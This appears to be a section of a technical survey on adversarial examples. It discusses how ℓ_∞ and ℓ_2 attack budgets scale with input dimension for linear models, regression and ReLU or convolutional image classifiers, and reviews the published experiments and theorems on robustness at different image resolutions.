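For independent features, ℓ_∞ training can recover sparsity when γ is below 1/2, although Xie and Huo conclude that it can do so only at γ = 1/2. Below 1/2, the pull toward zero exceeds the random errors, so irrelevant weights are zero with probability tending to one, but the relevant weights are more biased. To avoid this trade-off, Xie and Huo propose training twice, using the first estimates to set how far the simulated attacker may move each feature in the second round.

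The 1/√n rate is easy to confuse with the critical ℓ_∞ rate, 1/√d, because the two are of the same order in the proportional limit, but they serve different purposes. With 100 features and a million examples, 1/√n is 0.001 and 1/√d is 0.1. A radius of 0.001 is suitable for finding the irrelevant features, but an attack of that size flips only about 0.6% of the predictions of a classifier with dense Gaussian weights. Protecting against realistic attacks here requires a radius far above 1/√n, which introduces bias.

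### Linear regression and the scale of the inputs

In regression, as noted earlier, the attack adds the shift to the size of the prediction error. Ribeiro and Schön study the solution that fits all n training examples with the smallest Euclidean norm, and let d grow while n and ε stay fixed. For features of variance 1, its squared length is approximately

r² n/d + σ² / (d/n − 1),

where r is the length of the true weights and σ² is the variance of the noise. The length therefore falls like 1/√d. The ℓ_1 norm does not fall, because it is about 0.8√d times the Euclidean norm, as for random Gaussian weights. Ribeiro and Schön estimated the factor of 0.8 from experiments and state the underlying result as a conjecture.

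Dividing all inputs by some number multiplies the fitted weights by the same number, and therefore also the shift that an attack of fixed radius causes. Ribeiro and Schön consider dividing by √d, which gives the unit-length convention, and by √(ln d), which keeps the largest entry of a typical input roughly constant.

| Inputs | Shift from a fixed ℓ_2 radius | Shift from a fixed ℓ_∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
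| Features of variance 1 | falls like 1/√d | levels off |
| Divided by √(ln d) | falls like √(ln d / d) | grows like √(ln d) |
| Divided by √d | levels off | grows like √d |

Adding features makes the model safer, more vulnerable or neither, depending on the row, even though the data and the predictions are the same in every row. When inputs are divided by √d, more training data can also appear harmful, because the length of the weights levels off at a value proportional to √n. In every row, an ℓ_∞ attack gains a factor of √d over an ℓ_2 attack. This difference between the columns is more informative than the trends within them, because no rescaling removes it.

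Dohmatob and Scetbon give an explicit rule for choosing the penalty in regression. When the true weights w* are known, the minimiser of

(w − w*)ᵀ Σ (w − w*) + ε²‖w‖_*²

has the lowest possible error under attack, up to a constant factor that does not depend on the dimension, the covariance or the norm. For ℓ_2 attacks and features of variance 1, this is w*/(1 + ε²). Compared with the true weights, it adds a mean squared error of (ε²/(1 + ε²))² times the variance of the true score. That is 0.01% at a radius of 0.1, 25% at a radius of 1 and 81% at a radius of 3, so near-optimal robustness is almost free well below the critical scale and expensive above it. For features of variance 1/d, dε² replaces ε² in these expressions, and the costly radii begin at about 1/√d.

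The penalty that ℓ_2 adversarial training applies by itself is different. Setting the gradient of the expected error under attack to zero shows that the solution is a ridge regression with penalty

λ = ( ε² + 0.8 ε s/‖w‖_2 ) / ( 1 + 0.8 ε‖w‖_2/s ),

where s is the root-mean-square error without an attack. Since s and ‖w‖_2 depend on λ in turn, one has to solve for all three together. If s and ‖w‖_2 both equal 1, a radius of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.083, about eight times ε². At a radius of 1 the two coincide.

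Sabelli tracks this penalty during training by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each new example. In high dimensions, the error evolves as it would in ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty and a learning rate that both change with the ratio of ‖w‖_2 to s. As the fit improves and s falls relative to ‖w‖_2, the effective penalty weakens, even though the radius is constant. If this ratio converges, the final weights are a ridge solution, with a penalty that also depends on the learning rate. Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress toward the best robust weights, whereas a constant rate can guarantee such progress in ordinary least squares without noise.

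## Fixed pixel budgets and neural networks

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually use a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, such as 8/255 of the pixel range, instead of scaling it with image size at the critical rate. The limit approximates what a viewer would notice, without regard to the classifier's margins. For dense weights, the ratio of this fixed budget to the critical radius grows as √d, so larger images should be easier to attack. Researchers disagree about whether this explains why trained neural networks are vulnerable to such attacks.

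### Budgets based on perception

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, base the perturbation limit on the precision of digital images. An image with 8 bits per pixel cannot record differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to them. Their experiments often use much larger budgets. On handwritten digits, they let each pixel change by up to a quarter of its range, because the images are almost pure black and white and remain legible.

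Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the limit to other norms. A perturbation that changes every pixel by ε_∞ has an ℓ_q norm of ε_∞ d^{1/q}, so they use

ε = ε_∞ d^{1/q}

with ε_∞ independent of d. They also justify this by the ratio of the image's Euclidean length to that of the perturbation, to which they expect the eye to be sensitive. The average squared pixel value of a natural image hardly depends on its resolution, so the image's length grows like √d. To keep the ratio fixed, the ℓ_2 budget must grow like √d too.

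They extend this second argument to ℓ_1 attacks, where it fails. The best ℓ_1 attack puts the whole budget on one pixel value. With 3,072 values and ε_∞ = 8/255, it would change that value by 96 times the pixel range.

Dividing the perceptual budget by the critical rate for features of variance 1 gives

ε_∞ d^{1/q} / d^{1/q − 1/2} = ε_∞ √d.

The dependence on q cancels, so the rescaled radius grows like √d for every q. For Gaussian weights and q = 1, the logarithm in the critical radius adds a factor of √(ln d).

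### From linear growth to √d

When Goodfellow and colleagues wrote, the usual explanations for adversarial examples were that neural networks are extremely nonlinear and overfit their training data. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is enough. If the weights have an average absolute value of m, an ℓ_∞ attack can change the score by

ε m d.

Since ε does not depend on d, this change grows linearly with the number of features, so many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output.

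The argument gives the shift εmd but omits the margin. If m stays fixed, the typical margin grows like √d, so the shift grows only like √d relative to it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make the same correction through the size of the weights. Programmers usually initialize weights with variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so m falls like 1/√d and the shift grows like ε√d, while the margin stays of order 1.

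Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier on the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. An attack with a budget of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. They then attacked neural networks with the fast gradient sign method, which treats a network as linear. The attack made a network mislabel 89.4% of MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, a budget of about 0.2 standard deviations per pixel made a network mislabel 87% of images. These results support the view that networks are close enough to linear for the attack to work. They provide no evidence about how the budget must scale with d, because none of the experiments varied d on its own.

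### A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, whose standard deviation is about 0.25 of the pixel range, so a budget of 8/255 is about 0.125 standard deviations. If the values were independent and the classifier had Gaussian weights, the shift would be

0.8 × 0.125 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 standard deviations of the score.

Only about three predictions in 100 million would survive. The critical radius would be 0.97/255, just under one brightness level of an 8-bit image. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for photographs, the shift would be 39 standard deviations and the critical radius would be about a seventh of a brightness level.

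Trained networks can do far better than this. Adversarial training reduced the MNIST network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the same calculation gives a shift of about 18 standard deviations. The attack took a single step, and a stronger one might have caused more errors. On CIFAR-10, the four fast training methods in *SORA* kept at least 61% accuracy at 4/255, a budget that would leave only about 0.6% of a random linear classifier's predictions unchanged.

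The calculation fails partly because correlations between pixels change the margins but not the shift. With the pairwise correlation of 0.1 from the earlier example, a budget of 8/255 would shift the score by 0.4 standard deviations if all the weights were equal, and by 7.3 if half were 1 and half −1. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are much more strongly correlated, so a classifier that responds to broad patterns has larger margins than one that responds to fine differences between neighbours.

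Learned weights are also not random, because training aligns them with directions that distinguish the classes. Adversarial training penalises their dual norm as well. The figure of 5.5 standard deviations therefore applies to an untrained classifier on unstructured data. It measures how far 8/255 is from the critical scale but does not predict the error of any particular network.

### The gradient of an untrained network

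For small perturbations, the gradient of a neural network's output with respect to its input plays the same role as a linear classifier's weight vector. To first order, an attack with budget ε raises the training loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculate how this norm depends on d in an untrained network.

Each neuron in a layer of their networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The weights are random with mean zero and variance 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs, a standard choice called He initialisation. The researchers assume that each ReLU blocks its signal half the time, independently of the weights.

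The gradient of the output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths through the network from that pixel to the output. Each unblocked path contributes the product of the weights along it. The products for different paths are uncorrelated, so only their squares contribute to the expected squared gradient. In a network with two hidden layers of h₁ and h₂ neurons, each pixel has h₁h₂ paths to the output, and the expected square for each path is

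(1/d) × (1/h₁) × (1/h₂).

The factor of 2 in the weight variance cancels the 1/2 probability that a ReLU is active. Multiplying by the number of paths then gives 1/d, regardless of the number and width of the hidden layers.

Each entry of the gradient is therefore about 1/√d in size. The gradient's Euclidean norm does not depend on d, and its ℓ_{q*} norm is proportional to d^{1/q* − 1/2}, as for a random linear classifier whose weight vector has length 1. The product of this ℓ_{q*} norm and the perceptual budget ε_∞ d^{1/q} grows like √d for every q.

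The theorem also covers convolutional networks, in which each neuron processes a small patch of the image and neurons share weights. It requires every pixel to have equivalent connections to the output, which is nearly true away from the image's edges. It does not cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections do not have random weights of the required size.

Average pooling, which replaces a group of a neurons with their mean, reduces the gradient further. Its weights are 1/a, while random weights would be about 1/√a. If average pooling alone reduced the whole image to one value per channel, the gradient's entries would shrink as 1/d and the growth with √d would disappear. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks of each design and found that average pooling improved robustness at almost the same accuracy. The improvement was smaller than predicted, and the networks'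 gradients grew about tenfold during training.

A smaller gradient helps only if the margins do not shrink with it. For independent pixels, averaging would reduce the gradient and the margins by the same factor. Averaging helps on photographs because neighbouring pixels are similar, so their average keeps most of the signal.

### Random networks are almost linear

The gradient at an input determines the distance to the decision boundary only if the network is nearly linear over that distance. In that case, if the output is of order 1 and the gradient has length 1, the boundary is at a Euclidean distance of order 1. The input has length √d, so the perturbation needed to reach the boundary is smaller than the input by a factor of about √d.

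*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that small attacks exist for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) removes this restriction for two-layer networks and shows that one gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d is enough. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as the widths are polynomially related. It proves that a random ReLU network with wide layers stays close to linear, even though its gradient can jump abruptly.

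More recent proofs cover convolutional networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) places no limit on the width, but does not prove that perturbations of order ‖x‖/√d suffice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that they do, again with a single gradient step, if the depth is fixed and the width does not grow too much between layers. According to the paper, a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of this order, so the distance is essentially the smallest possible. This matches the critical ℓ_2 radius for linear classifiers, 0.674‖x‖/√d.

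These proofs concern untrained networks. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) cites measurements in which fully trained networks also had margins of order 1 on inputs of length √d.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. A ReLU network divides input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. The paper finds that an image and its attacked version lie in different regions, and that a line in the attack direction crosses more regions than a line in a random direction.

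The finding rules out exact linearity between the image and the attack. But a function can be nearly linear across many regions if its slope changes little overall, as Bartlett and colleagues proved for random networks. For trained networks, how much the slope changes matters more than the number of regions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the slope of the loss at an image was on average about half the slope in its surroundings. Some of this difference would occur even with a linear classifier, since the usual training losses steepen as the score moves toward the wrong side. The first-order estimate is therefore roughly the right size but can be too low by a factor of about two.

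### Attacking only some of the pixels

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the linear explanation by letting the attacker change only k of the d features. For a linear classifier and randomly chosen features, the sum of |w_i|^{q*} over the k features is about k/d times the sum over all of them. The shift therefore becomes

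ε (k/d)^{1/q*} ‖w‖_{q*}.

If networks behave the same way, the success rate should depend on ε and k only through ε(k/d)^{1/q*}. To match the success rate of an attacker who can change every pixel value, one who can change only a tenth of them would need ten times the ℓ_∞ budget, but only about 3.2 times the ℓ_2 budget.

Godfrey and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on MNIST and two larger residual networks, one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. For every image they drew a new random k-dimensional subspace, made up of either individual pixel values or random perpendicular directions, and ran an iterative gradient attack within it. The ImageNet attacks used 10,000 validation photographs at 224 × 224 pixels. The success rates for different k formed separate curves when plotted against ε. When they multiplied ε by k/d for ℓ_∞ attacks and by √(k/d) for ℓ_2 attacks, the curves almost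 coincided for all three networks. They judged the fit from the plots and did not calculate an error.

The success rate fell substantially only when k was below about 10% of d. Budgets well above the critical radius would explain this, since an attacker with an ℓ_∞ budget of ten times the critical radius can leave 90% of the pixels unchanged and still flip half of the predictions.

The two exponents are good evidence that the dual norm governs attacks on trained networks. The experiment does not test the full critical scaling, because the network and images, and therefore the margins, stay the same as k varies. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that attacking k of d features is effectively equivalent to an unrestricted attack on an input with k features. For dense linear classifiers, this is true under the unit-length convention but not for pixels of fixed variance. With fixed-variance pixels,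 restricting an ℓ_2 attacker to k features multiplies the shift by √(k/d), whereas a classifier with only k features has the same critical ℓ_2 radius as one with d.

Dohmatob and colleagues derive the same ℓ_2 factor from the geometry of random subspaces, since the projection of the gradient direction onto a random k-dimensional subspace has length about √(k/d). They mention an attack on ImageNet networks that succeeded more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 of about 150,000 pixel values. According to the formula, changing so few values requires an ℓ_2 budget about 9.5 times as large as changing all of them.

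### Enlarging an image without adding information

One can vary d without changing the classification problem by replacing every pixel with a b × b block of copies. This multiplies the number of features by b² but adds no information to the images.

The effect on a linear classifier depends on its weights. If the weights within each block are equal, the classifier averages each block, and a fixed pixel budget is as effective as on the original image. If the weights within each block are independent, the ℓ_1 norm grows by a factor of b², but the standard deviation of the score grows only by a factor of b, because random weights partly cancel within a block. The shift, measured in standard deviations, then grows by a factor of b, or as √d. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels per side would leave the shift at 5.5 standard deviations with equal weights and raise it to 44 with independent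 weights.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran this experiment on convolutional networks at 32, 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side. They gave all the networks the same number of parameters and widened the spacing within the filters to cover similar parts of the image at every size. The attack budget was 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fortieth of 8/255. For a linear classifier with independent Gaussian weights, this budget would flip about 11% of predictions at the smallest size and 74% at the largest, which leaves room to detect a trend. A budget of 8/255 would flip almost all predictions at every size.

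After ordinary training, the average ℓ_1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d and the networks became more vulnerable, although their accuracy without an attack was the same at all four sizes. Adversarial training slowed the growth. The growth nearly disappeared at a training radius of about 0.01% of the pixel range, where accuracy also began to fall. For a given accuracy, adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at every size, as though they had first reduced the images to their original size.

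The gradients on the training images stopped depending on d even with ordinary training, while those on test images still grew like √d. Training had therefore flattened the networks around the training images, but elsewhere the gradients scaled as they do at initialisation.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves that enlarging images in this way does not change how robust the best classifier can be. If every classifier on the original images is vulnerable at an ℓ_2 radius of ε with some probability, every classifier on the enlarged images is vulnerable at radius bε with at least the same probability, and vice versa. The change per pixel is the same in both cases, because the enlarged image has b² times as many pixels. The equivalence holds because a classifier for small images can classify large ones by averaging each block first, and an ℓ_2 perturbation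 of length bε changes the averages by at most ε. Conversely, a classifier for large images can classify small ones by enlarging them first, which turns a perturbation of length ε into one of length bε.

Shafahi and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, networks for the enlarged digits were much easier to attack. With adversarial training, the ℓ_2 radius needed for a given attack success rate doubled when the image side grew from 28 to 56 pixels and doubled again at 112, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers. Although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute vulnerability to the classifier and Shafahi and colleagues to the data, both groups found that raising the dimension by enlarging images makes ordinarily trained networks more vulnerable without making robustness harder to achieve.

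### Limits for every classifier

The case for blaming the data rests on bounds that hold for all classifiers. Shafahi and colleagues first consider inputs on a sphere of radius 1 and a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. A random input from that class is either misclassified or within distance ε of another label with probability at least

1 − V √(π/8) e^{−(d−1)ε²/2},

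where V is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution. If V is bounded, a radius of order 1/√d is enough, which is also the critical ℓ_2 rate for linear classifiers under the unit-length convention.

The agreement follows from the isoperimetric inequality used in the proof. Of all sets that cover half the sphere, a half-sphere has the smallest area just outside it. A linear classifier divides the sphere into two half-spheres. For uniformly distributed inputs, therefore, no other classifier that splits the sphere equally is more robust, and nonlinearity cannot improve on the 1/√d rate.

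For images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the corresponding ℓ_2 bound is

1 − U e^{−πε²} / (2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected from its proof.) If a class fills half of the cube of possible images evenly, U is 2. An attack of length 1 then succeeds on at least 98.6% of correctly classified and misclassified images combined, counting existing errors as successes, however many pixels there are.

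The bound is no stronger for ℓ_∞ attacks, so it requires a change comparable to the entire pixel range. If a sparse classifier checks only whether one pixel is brighter than one half, an ℓ_∞ attacker with budget ε can flip only a fraction 2ε of its predictions on uniformly random images. A bound for all classifiers must also hold for this one, so it cannot shrink with d.

Real photographs are far from uniformly distributed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube each class occupies by fitting a box around its images, aligned with their principal components, and writing the box's volume as e^{−λd}. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. The estimates are rough because the researchers had too few images for a box of non-zero volume and had to add rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies.

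The density U is at least e^{λd}, so the bound becomes useful only when the mean squared change per pixel exceeds about λ/π. At λ = 0.80, this means changing a typical pixel by half its range. Actual attacks succeed with much smaller changes, so for these photographs the theorem does not explain why networks are vulnerable or show that they must be.

Shafahi and colleagues compared MNIST enlarged to 3,136 features with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the photographs being more complex, which makes their distribution less concentrated. The comparison shows that the number of features alone does not determine robustness. It is weaker evidence for their explanation, because the two data sets differ in many other ways and they did not measure U.

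### Photographs at different resolutions

A photograph taken at higher resolution contains more information, unlike an image enlarged by copying pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore also shrank 256 × 256 ImageNet photographs, sorted into 12 classes, to smaller sizes. After ordinary training, vulnerability depended on dimension much as before. After adversarial training, however, the networks for the original photographs combined accuracy and robustness better than those for the reduced versions, because the extra detail was useful once training discouraged the networks from relying on it in ways that made them fragile.

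Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a larger study with 192 trained networks. They reduced photographs of seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30) and AI-generated images (ResynthDB) to four sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400. For every data set and size they trained four network designs, each in separate versions with ordinary training, adversarial training and each of two defences that clean the image before classification. They searched for the smallest successful ℓ_2 attack on each correctly classified image and recorded the mean squared change needed to succeed on 90% of these images.

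The table shows their results for the most robust network at each size, converted to a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value and an ℓ_2 radius.

| Data set | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | ℓ_2 radius, 64 × 64 | ℓ_2 radius, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2/255 | 0.46/255 | 0.93 | 1.3 |

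The number of features rises by a factor of 39. For a linear classifier with dense weights and independent pixels, the ℓ_2 radius would stay constant and the change per value would fall by a factor of √39, or 6.25. If resolution had no effect, as in the theorem on enlarged images, the change per value would stay constant and the radius would grow 6.25-fold. The networks fall between these cases. The change per value fell by a factor of 3.9 for VegSeed, 2.4 for Food-30 and 4.7 for ResynthDB. These factors correspond to powers of d between −0.23 and −0.42, compared with −0.5 for the linear classifier.

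These exponents describe the networks the researchers trained, and other training methods could produce different exponents. The most robust design sometimes changed with resolution, and the attacks give only upper limits on the smallest successful perturbation. The number of inputs to the network also cannot fully explain the effect of resolution. One of the four designs resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels before processing it. When this design was undefended, the mean squared change needed to fool it on Food-30 still fell by a factor of 6.5 between the smallest and largest images. Finer detail in the photographs and the attacker's ability to make finer changes could each account for some of that decline.
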